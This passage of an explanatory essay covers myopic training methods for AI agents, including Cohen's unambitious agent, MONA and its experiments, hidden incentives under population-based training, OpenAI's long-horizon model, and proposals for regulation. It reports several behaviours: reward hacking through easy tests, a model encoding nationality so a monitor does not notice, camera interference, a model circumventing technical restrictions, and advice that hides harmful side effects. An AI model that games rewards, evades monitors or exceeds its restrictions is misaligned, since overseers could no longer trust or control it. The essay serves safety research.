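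The agent maximises only its reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so influence over the outside world can't increase it. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be true even if the agent knew everything.

The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes replies and rewards. It plans most episodes using the most probable model, and a human mentor chooses the actions in the rest. The mentor takes over more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it, and less often as the agent's uncertainty falls. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, whatever the task. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an extended version of the paper,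 stresses that this result depends on when the mentor takes over, because exploring at random can fail in more general environments.

The proof assumes that the agent considers the correct model of the world and a correct model of the mentor from the start. To ensure this, the agent might have to consider every computable model and simulate the whole world many times over, which no real computer could do. Cohen and colleagues hope developers will one day add the same safety features to practical systems.

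The safety argument also depends on what the agent believes. If it wrongly believed that later events could change its reward, it would have a reason to influence them. Cohen and colleagues restrict the models the agent can consider and make a further assumption, but still claim only that it is "probably asymptotically unambitious". "Asymptotically" means the result holds in the limit, as the agent keeps learning, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour early on.

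Even if all these assumptions hold, the agent's advice could still be harmful. Suppose the operator asks for a cancer treatment and rewards the proposal that looks best. The agent gains nothing from a side effect that appears ten years later, but it has no reason to mention it if doing so would lower the reward. Like the chatbot that recommended televisions, the agent gets its reward before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

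### Approval that looks ahead

An agent that can't affect anything outside a sealed room is useless for many jobs, such as running a website. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for agents that act in the world, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. In particular, it targets multi-step hacks, where an early action increases reward only because it sets up a later one.

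In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. MONA reinforces each action only by

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It serves as a terminal value, but the overseer has to give it without seeing the action's results. An agent can still learn a long plan this way if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

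In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. Its tests earned a reward for being valid and correct but not for being thorough. This reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for code that passed the tests. Suppose that easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.09, but the code passes all of the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.09 and the thorough ones with 0.69, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.09 because it leaves out the later reward for the code.

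The model trained in the ordinary way earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better code. Both received the same feedback, so the difference came from whether training gave the tests each model wrote credit for the later reward. MONA removed a reason to write easy tests, but it added no reason to write thorough ones, because the feedback ignored thoroughness.

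In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on information about nationality without alerting the monitor, and it scored higher than it could have without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing it made no difference.

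The third experiment used a simple simulated grid, in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. When the approval was accurate, an agent that looked one step ahead did this as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to interfere with the camera and collect a second reward. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but some horizons still gave good results without interference.

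All three tasks were designed to make cheating possible, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The results show that MONA can remove the incentive for a multi-step hack, but not how well it would work on a job with thousands of steps.

MONA's protection also disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, a separate, fixed model made the final decision, and the researchers based approval on how that decision turned out. The model in training learned to influence the fixed model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

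MONA's approach conflicts with hindsight training, which improved the television chatbot by basing its feedback on simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't stop an agent from earning a high rating with a single misleading answer. They would rather solve that problem by improving the overseer's judgement than by showing the overseer outcomes, because feedback based on outcomes can reinforce hacks that take several steps. For a simple fact such as a television's resolution, hindsight seems the better choice. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent has many chances to influence how its results will look.

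### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't easily learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, top players at first thought one of its moves was a blunder. The move turned out to be brilliant, but an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

In theory, MONA finds the best policy if the approval perfectly reflects what the best policy would achieve after each action. If the approval reflects what an expert would achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning typically earns more measured reward than MONA, though some of that reward may come from hacks.

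In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which could do only limited harm, and recommended better monitoring instead. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. An agent trained to avoid a monitor's penalties may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the camera task with a learned model supplying the approval. The first two rows of the table come from data released with the original research, and the last row shows Heath's best result.

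| Training | Interfered with the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath's agent trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and usually failed at the task. It had barely learned to push a box and had little chance to learn to cheat, so the 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The learned approval also relied on a model that predicted which actions belonged to the undesired strategy. Real overseers may not be able to train such a model, since MONA is meant for hacks they can't recognise.

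### Harm that nobody planned

Suppose an agent runs a water pump for a week at a time. Skipping maintenance saves 1 a week, but after a year the pump breaks, which costs 500. An agent that counts only the current week has no reason to scheme to keep control of the pump next year, but it also has no reason to maintain the pump. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that removing an incentive to change something doesn't create an incentive to preserve it. They think this is often good for people's preferences, which people may have good reason to change, as in the therapy example.

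A short horizon protects better against harms that require a long plan, such as deceiving an operator for months, than against wear, pollution and other harms that happen unless someone prevents them. Even the protection against long plans is incomplete, because an agent might take the first step of a hack by chance if that step earns an immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues can't rule this out, though they think it is much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks.

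With MONA, the overseer can refuse to approve skipping maintenance, but only if she knows the pump will break. If she judges actions by their likely effects over the next three months, the agent will learn to skip maintenance. The agent's foresight can't extend much further than hers, and for effects over decades she may be as clueless as the donor choosing between nets and cash. The agent also has an incentive to make each action look more useful to her than it is.

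The overseer could consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders might correctly predict that an action will lead to a high reward without telling her that the reward will come from cheating, and she would then approve the first step of a hack. If she waited for the final result and based her approval on that, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should often estimate an action's usefulness themselves, without watching what the agent does next.

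### Patient behaviour from short-sighted training

An agent can still sacrifice immediate reward for later reward when developers set its discount factor to 0. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program's reward depends on both its current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
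| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A program that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. A program that ignores later rewards should defect every time.

Programs trained with a simple learning method defected. Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, which runs many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program's learning rule still ignored later rewards, but programs that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when it was time to copy the best.

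This happened even when the copying took place after every step, probably because a program that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated on the previous step too. A different method, Q-learning, sometimes led to cooperation without any copying. Q-learning uses past rewards to estimate how good each move is, and most of the program's experience of cooperating came after it had cooperated on the step before. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

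Krueger and colleagues partly remedied the problem by moving each program to a different copy of the game at every step, so that any benefit from cooperating went to another program. This brought cooperation close to the level seen with simple training in most cases, though small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The results date from 2020 and involve very simple programs, but the problem could arise in any company that tests several versions of a product. Suppose a company trains a chatbot only on ratings of single answers, then keeps whichever version has retained the most customers after three months. No version learned from anything after an answer, but the company has still selected for effects over three months, including any customer dependence on the chatbot.

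### Small changes that add up

A long-run change can happen without anyone selecting for it. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that tried to predict which type of article each user would click. Whenever it put a topic at the top, the user became more interested in that topic. Users who were less interested in the top article became less likely to return. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

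Population-based training made the audience change faster and changed users' interests more, though both also changed without it. Moving programs between copies of the simulation didn't work well as a remedy. The users' reactions were built into the simulation, so it doesn't show how much real news services change their readers.

Each step in such a process can seem harmless. If every recommendation raises a reader's interest in a topic by 0.1%, 1,000 recommendations raise it to about 2.7 times its original level. An overseer who judges them one at a time may approve them all, even if she would have rejected the overall change. To prevent this, she would have to judge each recommendation as part of a policy, by asking what would happen if the system made the same choice a thousand times.

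### Long tasks and the law

Companies have strong reasons to build systems that can work for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. A company that could only train such a system on steps its staff already understood might miss discoveries like this.

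The same persistence caused trouble when OpenAI used the model internally. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a technical restriction, but this one often looked for ways around it. OpenAI also found that each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. Its existing tests had missed these failures.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. These results are OpenAI's own assessment, and a test based on known failures may not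 show how well the safeguards catch new ones.

OpenAI kept the model's ability to work for a long time and instead extended the monitoring to cover the whole sequence of steps. Such a monitor can catch combinations of steps that an overseer judging each one separately would miss. But it has to recognise bad behaviour, while MONA is meant to remove the incentive for it in advance.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose legal restrictions on agents that plan over long periods. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this once the agents are capable enough. They would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

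OpenAI's experience partly supports this argument because the company's tests missed dangerous behaviour. But its staff discovered it through monitored use, and in at least one case the model openly described what it was doing. The proposal targets more capable agents that might behave well whenever they expected people to be watching. If Shah is right that training over a week mainly produces short-term reward seeking, the danger may still be some way off, though it could grow as companies train systems on longer tasks.

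A ban would also need a workable definition of long-term planning. Regulators could fairly easily check a limit on the length of training episodes, but the limit would miss the kind of patient behaviour that Krueger and colleagues found. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which regulators can observe more easily than an agent's goals. But such a rule might not cover a system that gives millions of people one-step advice about their pensions.
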